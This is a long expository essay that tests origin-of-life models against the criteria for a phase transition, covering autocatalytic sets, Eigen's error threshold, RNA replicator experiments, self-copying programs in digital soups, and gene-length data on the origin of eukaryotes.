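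Most reactions in a living cell would be far too slow without catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction without being used up. The cell's own reactions make these catalysts. Since 1971 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that life could have begun when a mixture of chemicals first made the catalysts for its own reactions, before any molecule could copy itself letter by letter.

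Such a mixture contains an autocatalytic set. Hordijk and Steel (2016), in *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions*, define it by two conditions. Every reaction in the set must have a catalyst that comes from the set or from the "food" that the surroundings supply. The reactions must also be able to build everything they consume from the food. In the smallest interesting example, A and B join to form AB, C and D join to form CD, and each product catalyses the formation of the other. One of the two reactions must first happen slowly without a catalyst before either can speed up. After that, the products can multiply exponentially while the food lasts.

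Kauffman's model chemistry consists of strings of 0s and 1s up to a maximum length *n*. Strings can join end to end or split at any point. With *n* = 5 there are 62 strings and 196 reactions, and with *n* = 20 there are about 2 million strings and 38 million reactions. Kauffman assigned catalysts at random, giving every string the same small probability *p* of catalysing any given reaction. Each extra letter doubles the number of strings and therefore the expected number of catalysts per reaction. However small *p* is, at some length so many reactions have catalysts that a self-sustaining set is almost certain to exist. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) puts this critical length at about 12 for *p* = 1/100,000, which matches simulations.

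Critics objected that this requires each molecule to catalyse too many reactions. With *p* fixed at 1/100,000, a string catalyses on average fewer than one reaction when *n* is 12, about 380 when *n* is 20, and about a trillion when *n* is 50, which is far more than any known enzyme catalyses.

Hordijk and Steel worked out how large *f*, the average number of reactions each molecule catalyses, must be for an autocatalytic set to form. If the longest molecules have *n* letters, there are roughly *n* times as many reactions as molecules, so each reaction has about *f*/*n* catalysts. To keep that number steady, *f* has to grow only in proportion to *n*, whereas Kauffman's original argument required it to grow exponentially. In simulations with *n* = 10, a set is nearly certain to form if each molecule catalyses two reactions on average, and each extra letter raises that requirement by only about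 0.02. Sets also form when a few molecules catalyse many reactions and most catalyse none, and they can survive when molecules block some reactions as well as catalysing others.

This answers the objection about the amount of catalysis. But the calculation covers only which reactions are possible, not how much of each molecule is present, and a set that is possible in theory may never get started in a dilute pond.

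Kauffman and Roli (2025), in *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, call the appearance of an autocatalytic set a first-order phase transition. Their control parameters are the ratio of reactions to molecules and the probability of catalysis, and they compare the change to the appearance of a giant cluster in a random network. This comparison undermines the first-order label, because first-order transitions are discontinuous and the random network's transition is continuous.

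A result that Hordijk and Steel cite gives better support for a jump. When every string is equally likely to be a catalyst, the first sets to appear are almost never small, and their minimum size grows exponentially with *n*. But a first-order transition also needs two phases that can exist under the same conditions, and a list of possible reactions doesn't provide them, because it either contains a set or does not.

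The probability of finding a set also doesn't sharpen into a step as the system grows. Every set has to start from the food. If the food is all strings of one or two letters, 32 reactions can turn it into something new, and the chance that none of them has a catalyst is about *e*<sup>−32*f*/*n*</sup>. For a given *f*/*n*, this chance of failure stays the same as *n* grows. Hordijk and Steel do prove that one threshold is perfectly sharp, but this is where all the reactions together form a single set. For strings of 0s and 1s, this happens at about *f* = 0.69*n*<sup>2</sup>, or 69 reactions per molecule when *n* is 10, far more than the two that are enough for some set to exist.

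Kauffman and Roli also cite evidence from living cells. Computer searches have found autocatalytic sets of small molecules, with no DNA, RNA or protein among them, in the metabolism of all 6,700 prokaryotes examined. The sets of ancient bacteria and archaea share a core of 172 reactions. Kauffman and Roli argue that if genes had come first, nothing would have required metabolism to be autocatalytic, so the core is probably older than genes. This conclusion seems premature. A cell has to make its own helper molecules, such as ATP, which carries energy around the cell, so evolution could have made metabolism autocatalytic after genes appeared. Nobody has yet shown that these sets can reproduce outside a cell.

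### A dead state and a living state

Models that track concentrations come closer to the physics of boiling and freezing. Wu and Higgs (2012), in *The origin of life is a spatially localized stochastic transition*, describe molecules that copy one another. Let *φ* be their concentration, as a share of the most that the available resources can support. In the simplest version,

d*φ*/d*t* = (*s* + *kφ*<sup>2</sup>)(1 − *φ*) − *uφ*.

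Here *s* is the slow rate at which such molecules form by chance, *u* is the rate at which they break down, and *k* is the strength of catalysed copying. *φ* is squared because copying takes two molecules, one as the catalyst and one as the template.

With *s* = 0.02, *u* = 1 and *k* = 9, gains and losses balance at three concentrations: 2.5%, 10.2% and 87.3%. The lowest and highest are stable, so the mixture returns to them after a small disturbance, while 10.2% is a tipping point. Wu and Higgs call the low state dead and the high state living.

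The control parameter is *k*, and both states are stable when *k* is between about 3.9 and 13.5. If *k* rose slowly from a low value, the mixture would stay dead until *k* reached 13.5, and if *k* then fell, the mixture would stay alive until *k* dropped to 3.9. This is hysteresis, as in water that stays liquid below 0 °C. If molecules form by chance fast enough, the range with two stable states disappears and the mixture passes smoothly from dead to living, much as water under high enough pressure becomes a gas without boiling.

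Wu and Higgs argue that the real world must lie in the range where both the living and non-living states are stable. Living things exist, but life does not arise in every puddle, and supplying oxygen does not revive an animal that has suffocated.

Only a chance fluctuation can then move the mixture from the dead state to the living one. Wu and Higgs simulated this on a grid where each site held up to three molecules. Copying happened only where exactly two molecules shared a site, which left room for the copy. Small clusters kept forming and vanishing until one grew large enough to survive and spread over the whole grid. When Wu and Higgs stopped molecules from forming by chance, the isolated molecules elsewhere disappeared but the living patch kept spreading. Ice forms in supercooled water in the same way, from a crystal that happens to pass a critical size.

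The effect of a system's size on the transition depends on mixing. In a well-stirred system, a larger volume makes the transition harder, because many more molecules would have to fluctuate together. Where molecules move slowly, a larger area makes it easier, because the transition can start in more places. A grid ten times as wide has a hundred times as many starting places, so the wait for the transition is about a hundredth as long. But if diffusion is too slow, molecules rarely meet, which hinders the transition.

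Wu and Higgs infer that life probably began once, in one place, and spread quickly. They accept that the evidence would also fit several origins with only one surviving lineage. The molecules in their model have no sequences, so any replicator copies any other equally well.

*The Emergence of Life as a First Order Phase Transition* (Mathis, Bhattacharya and Walker, 2015) simulates molecules as chains of two types of unit, 0 and 1, in a closed box that holds 500 of each. Chains grow one unit at a time, break at random, and can copy themselves once they have seven units. In the main version, chains rich in 0s copy faster and chains rich in 1s break more slowly.

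The box spends a long time with most of its units single or in pairs, then changes abruptly to a state dominated by chains made almost entirely of 0s or almost entirely of 1s. Replicators exist in both states, but selection among them determines where the material goes only in the second. The waiting times fit an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of a switch in the next moment doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. Many times, replicators multiply briefly and then fall back without causing a switch. The chains that start a switch are usually mixtures of 0s and 1s, unlike the chains that dominate after it. If early life behaved like this, today's molecules may reveal little about the ones that started it.

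Mathis and colleagues held the rates fixed, and the switch came with time, not from moving a control parameter through a threshold. They measured it by the mutual information between the replicators and the free units, which is how much you can tell about the make-up of one from the make-up of the other. The mutual information fell from about 3 to 0.25 in the main version, but rose in another version where the best replicators resembled their surroundings. They call it "perhaps" an order parameter, and leave open whether the phase transition is more than a useful analogy.

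### Eigen's error threshold

Replicators also have to preserve the information they carry. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence can be before copying errors destroy that information.

Suppose that one sequence, called the master sequence, multiplies *σ* times as fast as every other. This ratio is its superiority. If each letter has a probability *ε* of being wrong in the copy, a copy of *L* letters is perfect with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*L*</sup>, or about *e*<sup>−*εL*</sup>. The master sequence persists only if its perfect copies still outpace its rivals, so *σe*<sup>−*εL*</sup> must be greater than 1. The maximum length is therefore

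*L*<sub>max</sub> ≈ (ln *σ*)/*ε*.

With a superiority of 10 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is ln(10)/0.01, or about 230 letters. Raising the superiority to 100 only doubles the limit to about 460, because the limit depends on the logarithm of superiority. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% instead raises the limit to about 2,300.

The equations in Solé and De Domenico's review also give the master sequence's share of the population:

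*x* = (*σe*<sup>−*εL*</sup> − 1)/(*σ* − 1).

For the same superiority and error rate, the share is 56% at 50 letters, 30% at 100, 4% at 200 and zero from 230 onwards. It falls to zero without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly there, as in a continuous transition. The population also recovers more slowly from disturbances near the threshold, taking seven to eight times as long at 200 letters as at 100. Beyond the threshold, selection can no longer maintain the superior sequence, and the population drifts among the possible sequences.

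The theory has some support from RNA viruses, which lack the machinery to repair copying errors. Their error rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to genome length, as the formula suggests. But the formula assumes that one sequence replicates much better than the others, which are all equally poor. If many sequences replicate reasonably well, the threshold can become a gradual change.

The threshold leads to a paradox. Accurate copying seems to need an elaborate enzyme, and a sequence that encodes or forms such an enzyme has to be long. But a long sequence can't survive without accurate copying, so it's unclear how either could have come first.

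One solution is a shorter enzyme. When Wu and Higgs wrote, all known RNA molecules that could copy RNA were well over 100 letters long. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) reports that chemists have since evolved one with only 45. With a superiority of 10, a 45-letter sequence survives error rates of up to about 5%, while a 150-letter sequence survives only up to about 1.5%.

Selection can also preserve a function instead of an exact sequence. Many RNA sequences can do the same job, and a population can drift among them without losing that function.

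Eigen and the chemist Peter Schuster proposed a third, the hypercycle, in which several short sequences form a ring and each helps to copy the next. Each sequence stays below the limit, but three sequences of 200 letters together carry 600. Solé and De Domenico analyze a ring of two members that copy themselves at rates of 0.3 and 0.2. The faster one eliminates the slower unless the strength of their mutual help exceeds 0.1, the difference between their rates. Above that threshold, the slower one's share rises from zero, reaching 25% when the strength is 0.2.

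The hypercycle is vulnerable to parasites, molecules that get copied without helping to copy anything else. In a well-mixed solution, parasites that are copied quickly enough will take over, and the population collapses because nothing is left to do the copying. Keeping the molecules in separate compartments limits the damage, since a compartment full of parasites collapses without affecting the others.

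### Life in steps

Pascal, Pross and Sutherland (2013) argue in *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life* that a single leap from chemistry to anything like a modern cell is too improbable to take seriously. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible RNA sequences of 50 letters. Making each of them once in a billion years would take 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> new sequences every second. Making every 100-letter sequence in the same time would take several tens of Earth masses of RNA every day.

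They conclude that life must have come about in stages, each with a reasonable chance of following from the one before. Suppose that life needed ten improvements, each with a one in a thousand chance per attempt. The chance of getting all ten at once is one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But if each improvement persists until the next arrives, all ten would take about 10,000 attempts.

The argument therefore depends on what could make the intermediate stages last. Pascal and colleagues propose dynamic kinetic stability, the persistence of a population whose members are short-lived but reproduce fast enough to replace themselves. It requires a constant supply of energy, because near chemical equilibrium a catalyst speeds up the reverse reaction as well as the forward one, so there is no net growth. Such populations would be partly alive. On this view there is no clear boundary between living and non-living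 matter, and where to draw a line is a philosophical question.

The calculation of the odds is a weaker objection to the phase transition models than it may seem. It assumes that only one exact sequence would work, and none of the models needs a modern cell, or even a 100-letter molecule, to appear at once. Pascal and colleagues themselves cite Wu and Higgs as an example of the feedback that the stages would need. But they are right that no transition in these models leads all the way from chemistry to life. A mixture that reaches Wu and Higgs's living state has molecules that copy one another, but it still lacks membranes, metabolism and a genetic code.

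Koonin proposes that compartments with their own chemistry came first, because copying genetic material needs a steady supply of energy and building blocks. In his account, these protocells had no genes and grew and split by simple physics, as fatty bubbles do in the laboratory when they become too large to be stable. Short RNA molecules formed inside, and some came to be copied. The first replicators were probably parasites that used up their hosts' resources, and some later became useful by catalysing reactions that their hosts needed. Separate genes then merged into chromosomes, which gave an advantage to cells that divided evenly and defended themselves against parasites.

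*Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) simulates competition between protocells with genes and protocells without them. Useful genes make a protocell more likely to divide successfully, but copying any gene uses resources. The protocells with genes won when gene copying kept pace with cell division. When genes multiplied much faster than the cells divided, parasites took over early and the protocells without genes won.

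In the simulations, protocells with genes did better when they divided their contents at random. If a protocell contains nine useful genes and nine parasites, random division gives each daughter an 8% chance of inheriting at least two useful genes and no parasites, and such daughters founded the winning lineages. When protocells divided everything equally, both daughters inherited parasites, and the protocells with genes always lost.

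Koonin doubts that anyone can define objectively when life began. His best candidate is the point when selection began to act on replicators and whole protocells at the same time. By his account, the first transition in individuality joined two unlike partners, as the origin of the eukaryotic cell did later, except that the replicators had arisen inside the protocells.

Even if life began in a series of steps, some of them could have been sudden. *Multistable Protocells Can Aid the Evolution of Prebiotic Autocatalytic Sets* (Singh and Jain, 2023) models a protocell containing an autocatalytic set that can be active or inactive. Chance reactions occasionally switch the set on abruptly. The protocell then grows and divides faster, and its descendants gradually take over the population.

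### The models and the four tests

| Model | Control parameter | Order parameter | Does the change sharpen with size? | Coexistence or critical behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocatalytic sets (Hordijk and Steel) | Reactions catalysed per molecule | Share of reactions that belong to the set | Proved only for a set that includes every reaction | None, because the model has no concentrations |
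| Dead and living states (Wu and Higgs) | Strength of catalysed copying | Concentration of replicators, less its value in the dead state | Yes if well stirred, since chance switches become rarer | Two stable states, hysteresis and growing patches |
| Fixed stock of material (Mathis and colleagues) | None, because the switch comes with time | Perhaps mutual information | Not established | Two long-lived states |
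| Error threshold (Eigen) | Error rate per letter | Share of the master sequence | Yes, with the length of the sequence | Recovery slows near the threshold |

Eigen's threshold most clearly qualifies as a phase transition. In a short sequence, mutants sometimes turn back into the master sequence, which rounds off the kink, but the rounding disappears as the sequence gets longer. Solé and De Domenico add that the model is mathematically equivalent to the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. But the threshold limits what existing replicators can preserve, and a lineage that crosses it loses its information. It does not explain how the first replicators arose.

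Wu and Higgs's model is the best case that the origin of life was itself a phase transition, and it resembles a first-order one. Solé and De Domenico distinguish phase transitions, which need many parts, from bifurcations, which can happen in a system with a single variable. When an equation like Wu and Higgs's gains or loses a stable state, the change is a bifurcation. Wu and Higgs's grid simulations do have many parts, and a living patch spreads through the grid much as ice spreads through freezing water.

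The table omits a thermodynamic theory by the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues, who describe the origin of life as one phase transition among several in evolution.

### From a model to the early Earth

A result about a model shows what would happen in any chemistry that meets the model's assumptions, but simulation cannot show whether the early Earth had such a chemistry.

Wu and Higgs found the same dead and living states in a detailed model of RNA and in their one-line equation, and they cite similar results from other groups. They attribute the agreement to two shared features: catalysts that speed up the production of more catalysts, and limited resources. If the early Earth had a chemistry with both, we can reasonably expect two stable states even though nobody knows the details. The exact numbers in any one simulation are much less reliable because they depend on more assumptions.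 Mathis and colleagues, for example, chose seven units as the minimum length of a replicator so that replicators would be rare but would still turn up during a run.

Chemists could also check the equation's condition for a living state. If replicators almost never form by chance, *k* must be more than four times *u*, so catalysed copying has to be fast compared with breakdown. Nobody knows either rate for the early Earth, or even which molecules to measure. A laboratory mixture could still provide evidence that such a transition is possible. The clearest sign would be hysteresis, in which a mixture seeded with replicators sustains them under the same conditions in which an unseeded one stays dead.

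## Has the start of self-copying been observed in a laboratory or a computer?

Self-copying programs have arisen from random code many times. Nobody has yet seen a mixture of simple chemicals begin to copy itself without help, although chemists have made separate parts of the process work.

Most of the laboratory experiments use RNA, since it can be both gene and enzyme (an RNA enzyme is called a ribozyme). Copying takes two steps. First, building blocks pair with the letters of an RNA strand (A with U, C with G) and join into a complementary strand. Copying the complement then gives back the original. An unaided self-copier would carry out both steps itself, use small building blocks, and work fast enough to replace the molecules that break down.

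### RNA fragments that assemble one another

The task is easier if the RNA only has to join a few large pieces. Hayden and Lehman, in *Self-Assembly of a Group I Intron from Inactive Oligonucleotide Fragments*, cut a ribozyme of about 200 letters into four fragments of 39 to 63 letters. No fragment was active by itself, but four clinging together worked well enough to join other fragments into complete ribozymes. Up to 17% of the fragments became complete ribozymes within eight hours.

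In 2012 Nilesh Vaidya, Niles Lehman and colleagues used this system to compare selfish and cooperative ribozymes. The selfish ones assembled copies of themselves, while the cooperative ones formed a ring of three, a small autocatalytic set in which each ribozyme assembled the next. Chemistry World's *Ribozymes that cooperate outdo autocatalytic rivals* reports that the cooperative ribozymes outdid the selfish ones when both used the same building blocks.

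But the chemists had already built nearly all of the sequence into the fragments. *RNA Synthesis by in Vitro Selected Ribozymes for Recreating an RNA World* points out that such systems have little room to evolve, because new sequences cannot arise letter by letter. In National Geographic's *A network of molecules, building each other at the dawn of life*, the biochemist Nick Lane calls the networks "probably too clean and tidy" for the early Earth, where minerals and other chemicals would have interfered.

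### RNA that evolves with borrowed machinery

In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman mixed RNA with an enzyme that a virus uses to copy its genes, and the RNA evolved in the test tube. Quanta Magazine (2022) describes this as the first experimental demonstration of Darwinian evolution among molecules. Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Tokyo has developed the idea much further.

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) started with an RNA that carries the gene for the main part of an RNA-copying enzyme. They sealed it in tiny droplets with the machinery that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to make proteins. The machinery made the enzyme, and the enzyme copied the RNA. After five hours they diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones, stirred them so that they fused and split, and repeated the cycle.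 Some copying errors deleted the enzyme gene, which produced parasitic RNAs that depended on enzymes made from other RNAs.

At round 120 there were two lineages of hosts and one of parasites, and the hosts did not copy each other. By round 228 there were three host lineages and two parasite lineages, and one host's enzyme copied all five. The lineages' shares of the population had varied widely, but they became fairly stable over roughly the last 50 of the 240 rounds. Two further runs, which branched off at round 76, diversified similarly but with different mutations.

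This is good evidence that a single replicator can evolve into a community. It does little to explain how copying starts, because the experimenters began with a working replicator and supplied fresh protein-making machinery in every round.

### A ribozyme of 45 letters

The closest approach to unaided copying is QT45, the 45-letter ribozyme that Koonin mentions. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) evolved it from about 12 trillion random sequences, as they describe in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*. Earlier ribozymes had about 150 to 300 letters. One of them copied other RNA exponentially in 2025, according to Space Daily's *Chemists have demonstrated for the first time how RNA may have copied* (2026), but none could make either of its own two strands. A long ribozyme has more letters to copy, and its tight folds get in the way of copying.

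QT45 works in ice at −7 °C and uses three-letter building blocks. Given all 64 possible blocks, it made its own complement with 94.1% accuracy per letter. In a separate reaction, it made a copy of itself from the complement, but Gianni and colleagues had to supply a chosen set of blocks and one ready-made piece of six letters. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% in 72 days.

That yield is far too low to replace what is lost. Under the team's standard conditions, half of the QT45 molecules break down in about 117 days, so roughly a third would break down in 72 days. Production would have to rise more than a hundredfold to match that loss.

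Accuracy is also a problem because of the error threshold. On a 33-letter test sequence, QT45 was 92.6% accurate, while a ribozyme more than five times as long was 89.5% accurate. Gianni and colleagues calculate that at QT45's accuracy, working versions would make up less than 0.5% of a replicating population. At the 97.4% accuracy that another large ribozyme has reached, the share would be about 12%.

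QT45 must also fold to act as an enzyme and unfold to act as a template, a conflict that better chemistry may not easily remove. It tends to stick to its complement, which stops it from doing either. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) adds that separated strands rejoin much faster than new ones can grow.

QT45 has performed both halves of the cycle, but separately, with purified ingredients and a template that chemists supplied. The experiment is more encouraging about how easily such a ribozyme could arise. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10<sup>16</sup> would fold like QT45, which gave them roughly a one in 900 chance of finding one in their pool. They found it, along with two unrelated RNA-copying ribozymes. They may have been very lucky, but more likely many other short sequences can also copy RNA.

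### Random programs that start copying

For many years, experiments with self-copying programs started with a replicator that a person had written. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, copies of Ray's program competed for memory and processor time, and parasites evolved among them. Avida, a later system, gives extra processor time to programs that solve logic problems. Researchers can learn a lot about evolution from both systems, but not how self-copying begins.

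Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes instead. Their main language, BFF, is a variant of a deliberately minimal one called Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, change a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or form loops. The other values do nothing when executed. The experiment ran as follows:

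1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end into one program of 128 bytes.
3. Run it for at most 8,192 steps. The program can overwrite any part of itself, including the half that came from its partner.
4. Cut the result in two and put both halves back.
5. Repeat with other pairs. One round of pairings across the soup is an epoch. Also change a few bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%.

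No rule rewards copying or any other behavior, but if a program happens to copy itself over its partner, the soup then contains two copies of it.

To detect a takeover, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared two measures of the soup's size in bits per byte. The first is the size if you knew only how common each byte value was, and the second is the size after a standard compression program has shrunk it. Random bytes need about 8 bits each by either measure, so the difference is near zero. If the soup held only copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the measures would be 6 and almost 0. The team counted a difference of at least 1 as a transition.

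They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Length in epochs | Runs with a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | 40% |
| No mutation | 16,000 | About the same |
| No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Standard, stopped early | 128 | 3 runs in 1,000 |
| One hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22% |

They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. Mutation is clearly not necessary, and the 128-epoch runs suggest that few soups contained a successful replicator from the start.

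A later paper from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), weakens the conclusion. The compression measure detects replicators only after they have taken over, so the team built a detector that can identify a single replicator. It runs a program against random partners for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive. In the team's version of the language, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested.

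Knierim and colleagues then dropped the interactions and generated random programs. When all byte values were equally likely, finding a self-replicator took 29 million programs. When half the bytes were instructions, it took 450,000. Adding the value 64 to the favoured half, which helps a program position its pointers, cut this to 94,000. They conclude that interaction gives no special advantage in finding replicators.

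I would put it less strongly, because someone who knew the language chose the winning mixtures. When Knierim and colleagues limited random changes to about the rate seen in the soup, uniform mutation needed 200 to 950 million programs, far more than interaction did. Interaction therefore did better than blind mutation but worse than well-chosen mixtures.

### The wait and the spread

In these soups, a replicator that survives takes a long time to appear, but once established it spreads rapidly.

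The timing of the transition looks like pure chance, with no sign in these figures that a soup gets closer to it as time passes. If 40% of runs make the transition within 16,000 epochs and the chance per epoch is constant, that chance is about one in 31,000. This predicts about four transitions per 1,000 runs in the first 128 epochs, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw three. Many replicators also fail to take over. Even the hand-written one took over in only 22% of runs, partly because its partner's code runs first half the time and can destroy it.

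The copies spread exponentially. If their number doubled every epoch, one replicator would fill a soup of 131,072 programs in 17 epochs. On a grid where programs meet only their neighbours, this takes longer because the copies advance as a wave.

Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that combined copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

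On a graph against time, the jump is the spread of replicators. The wait for the first replicator determines whether and when the jump happens, and it depends heavily on how short a replicator can be. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions. Of these, 914 could replicate, or one in 229 million, and no shorter program could.

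Estimates of how long self-copying would take to arise by chance can be badly wrong if they assume that only one replicator is possible. Avida's usual hand-written ancestor has 15 instructions, and a thousand fast processors would need about 50,000 years to find that exact program by random search. Yet *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 different replicators among only a billion random programs of the same length.

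### Did the choice of language decide the result?

BFF has an instruction that copies a byte and a loop to repeat it, so a replicator can be very short. A sceptic can fairly object that the designers built most of what self-copying requires into the language. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, take this objection further. They argue that a program in a soup copies only its own description and relies on the interpreter, the software that reads and executes the code, which never needs copying. They also prove that a system can be capable of any computation and still be unable to support self-replication.

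Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried other languages. With a version of Forth, almost every run made the transition within 1,000 epochs, but a sceptic could still object that they had chosen the instructions and that a single byte could copy itself. Replicators also arose with the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. This is better evidence, because nobody designed the Z80 for this purpose. Early replicators used the instructions for storing temporary data, and later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory.

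Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, removed the block-copying instructions from the Z80. Replicators still arose, and the population later switched to a loop that copied one byte at a time. This switch took much longer, and happened consistently only when programs that solved mathematical problems got more chances to interact. Without that advantage, it was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

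Replicators did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. They devised a variant that needed only 25, but random soups still showed no change after billions of executions. The chance of generating 25 particular bytes at random is about one in 10<sup>60</sup>, though other replicators may exist.

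The sceptic is right that the language matters a great deal, but the result does not depend on one specially built language. Replicators arise in languages where a short piece of code can copy itself. The point about the interpreter still stands and marks a large difference from chemistry, where a ribozyme has to be both the code and the machine that copies it. This causes difficulty for QT45, which must be folded to copy and unfolded to be copied.

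### The four tests

Cicala and colleagues call the appearance of self-replication "a critical phase transition". The soups do have a reasonable order parameter, the share of programs that are copies of a replicator, and the compression measure is a workable proxy for it.

These experiments have no control parameter with a threshold, and no parameter changes during a run. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues varied the mutation rate between runs, but higher rates generally just made the transition happen sooner. Eigen's error threshold implies that a high enough rate should destroy the replicators, but the rates they tested were far below that level.

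A larger soup should not make the change sharper either. More room means a shorter wait, as on Wu and Higgs's grid, so in a soup a thousand times larger the average wait should fall from about 31,000 epochs to 31. Self-copiers would need 27 doublings to fill it instead of 17, so the change would start sooner but take slightly longer to spread.

The evidence for two long-lived states is much better. A SUBLEQ soup stays random through billions of executions, yet when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working replicator, copies often took over quickly. The same rules can sustain a soup with replicators or one without, as in Wu and Higgs's model. To test for hysteresis more fully, researchers could raise the mutation rate until the replicators died out, then lower it and record whether they returned at the same mutation rate.

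## Did complex cells and multicellular life appear suddenly?

Studies that date genes suggest that the eukaryotic cell took about a billion years to assemble. Its origin looks sudden if one compares only living species, because every living eukaryote descends from an ancestor that already had a nucleus, mitochondria and an internal skeleton, and no living organism is halfway between that ancestor and a bacterium or archaeon. Multicellular life has arisen many times, and yeast has taken the first step toward it in a laboratory within two months.

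### Genes that outgrew their proteins

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit claim that eukaryotes arose through a phase transition. The claim is based on the lengths of genes and proteins. A cell reads three letters of DNA for each amino acid (the building block of proteins), so a protein of 500 amino acids needs 1,500 letters of coding sequence. Eukaryotic genes also contain non-coding stretches, mostly introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein.

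The team collected the lengths of almost 150 million genes from 33,627 genomes and matched them with protein lengths for 6,519 species. In bacteria and archaea, genes and proteins lengthen together, because nearly the whole gene codes for protein. Once the average gene reaches about 1,500 letters, proteins stop lengthening at about 500 amino acids, and genes grow further by adding non-coding sequence.

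Their order parameter is the non-coding share of the average gene, 1 − 3*P*/*L*, where *L* is the average gene length in letters and *P* the average protein length in amino acids. It is about zero up to 1,500 letters and then follows 1 − 1,500/*L*, which gives 50% at 3,000 letters, 90% at 15,000 and 98% at the human average of 68,287. The data fit well, with a share under 10% in 98.9% of species below 1,500 letters and only 1.1% of those above. Muro and colleagues call this a second-order, or continuous, phase transition.

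They also offer a model that predicts where the threshold should fall. Many mutations lengthen a gene in proportion to its length, for instance by duplicating part of it. The model repeatedly picks a gene at random and multiplies its length by a random factor, which makes the average length grow exponentially. Fitted to the genomes, it gives

*L* = 554 *e*<sup>0.00101*t*</sup>,

where *t* is the time in millions of years since the last universal common ancestor (the population from which all living things descend).

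The next step borrows from computer science. Some search problems are easy when small, hardest at an intermediate size, and easier again beyond it, where a different type of solution becomes available. Muro and colleagues treat evolution as a search and measure its difficulty as the time spent per letter of gene:

*t*/*L* = ln(*L*/554)/(0.00101 *L*).

This is greatest when ln(*L*/554) = 1, so the critical length is *e* × 554, or about 1,506 letters. Genes reach that length after 1/0.00101 million years, or about 990 million years. The team puts the common ancestor at 3.6 billion years ago, which dates the threshold to about 2.6 billion years ago. They argue that evolution could no longer find useful longer proteins at that point, and that non-coding sequence got around this limit because cells can use it to regulate genes and to make several proteins from one gene.

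### How much of the curve is arithmetic?

Much of the curve follows from the limit on protein length, because the non-coding share is calculated from gene length and protein length. If proteins stop at 500 amino acids while genes keep growing, the share has to be 1 − 1,500/*L*, where *L* is gene length in nucleotides, and the curve has to bend where proteins stop growing.

Protein length does have a ceiling. Nevers, Glover and colleagues (2023), in *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life*, compared 2,326 species and found a typical median protein length of 270 amino acids in bacteria, 242 in archaea and 353 in eukaryotes. Genome size and gene length vary far more. They infer that selection holds protein length roughly constant, but consider the mechanism an open question. Long proteins take more resources to make and may fold more slowly, and either could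 produce a ceiling without the search for longer proteins becoming too hard.

The peak in difficulty is also a property of exponential growth. If you put 100 euros in a savings account at any fixed rate of interest and divide the years elapsed by the balance, the result is greatest when the balance reaches 272 euros (100 × *e*), although saving becomes no harder at that point. Similarly, the peak at 1,506 letters would appear whether or not long proteins were hard to find.

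The arithmetic doesn't explain why *e* × 554 should match the length at which proteins stop growing. This match is the best evidence for the theory, but the 554 is an extrapolation back to an ancestor that nobody can observe. It depends on another fitted number, the average logarithm of gene length in that ancestor, which the team estimates at 6.18. Raising that number by 0.1, with the other fitted values unchanged, would move the predicted threshold from about 1,500 letters to almost 1,700, so the match could be luck.

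### Gene length and the four tests

The proposal passes the first test for a phase transition because it has a measurable order parameter. Its control parameter, average gene length, is less satisfactory because nothing outside the genome sets it and it also appears in the formula for the order parameter.

Muro and colleagues do not test whether the change sharpens with size. In the search problems that inspired them, size means problem size, which here is gene length. Gene length would therefore have to be both the size and the control parameter. Claims about language models also often use one variable for both.

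Their evidence on the fourth test is that the non-coding share varies more among species whose genes average about 1,500 letters than among those with much shorter or longer genes. The team interprets this as critical slowing down, and the peak remains when they sample at most ten species at each length. But nobody has disturbed a genome near the threshold and timed its recovery, and the ceiling would produce a peak even without critical slowing down. If average protein length varied by 20% either way between species, the coding share could be anything from 75% to 100% at 1,600 letters, but only 8% to 12% at 15,000. Well below the threshold, genes have almost no non-coding sequence, so its share can't vary much.

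The threshold also doesn't separate eukaryotes from other life. Many single-celled fungi and some protists have nuclei but lie on the coding side with the bacteria. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond gene length*, found that the protist *Kipferlia bialata* already has genes in several pieces at an average length of 681 letters. So if there is a transition here, it is in the structure of genes, and the eukaryotic cell could have arisen before or after it.

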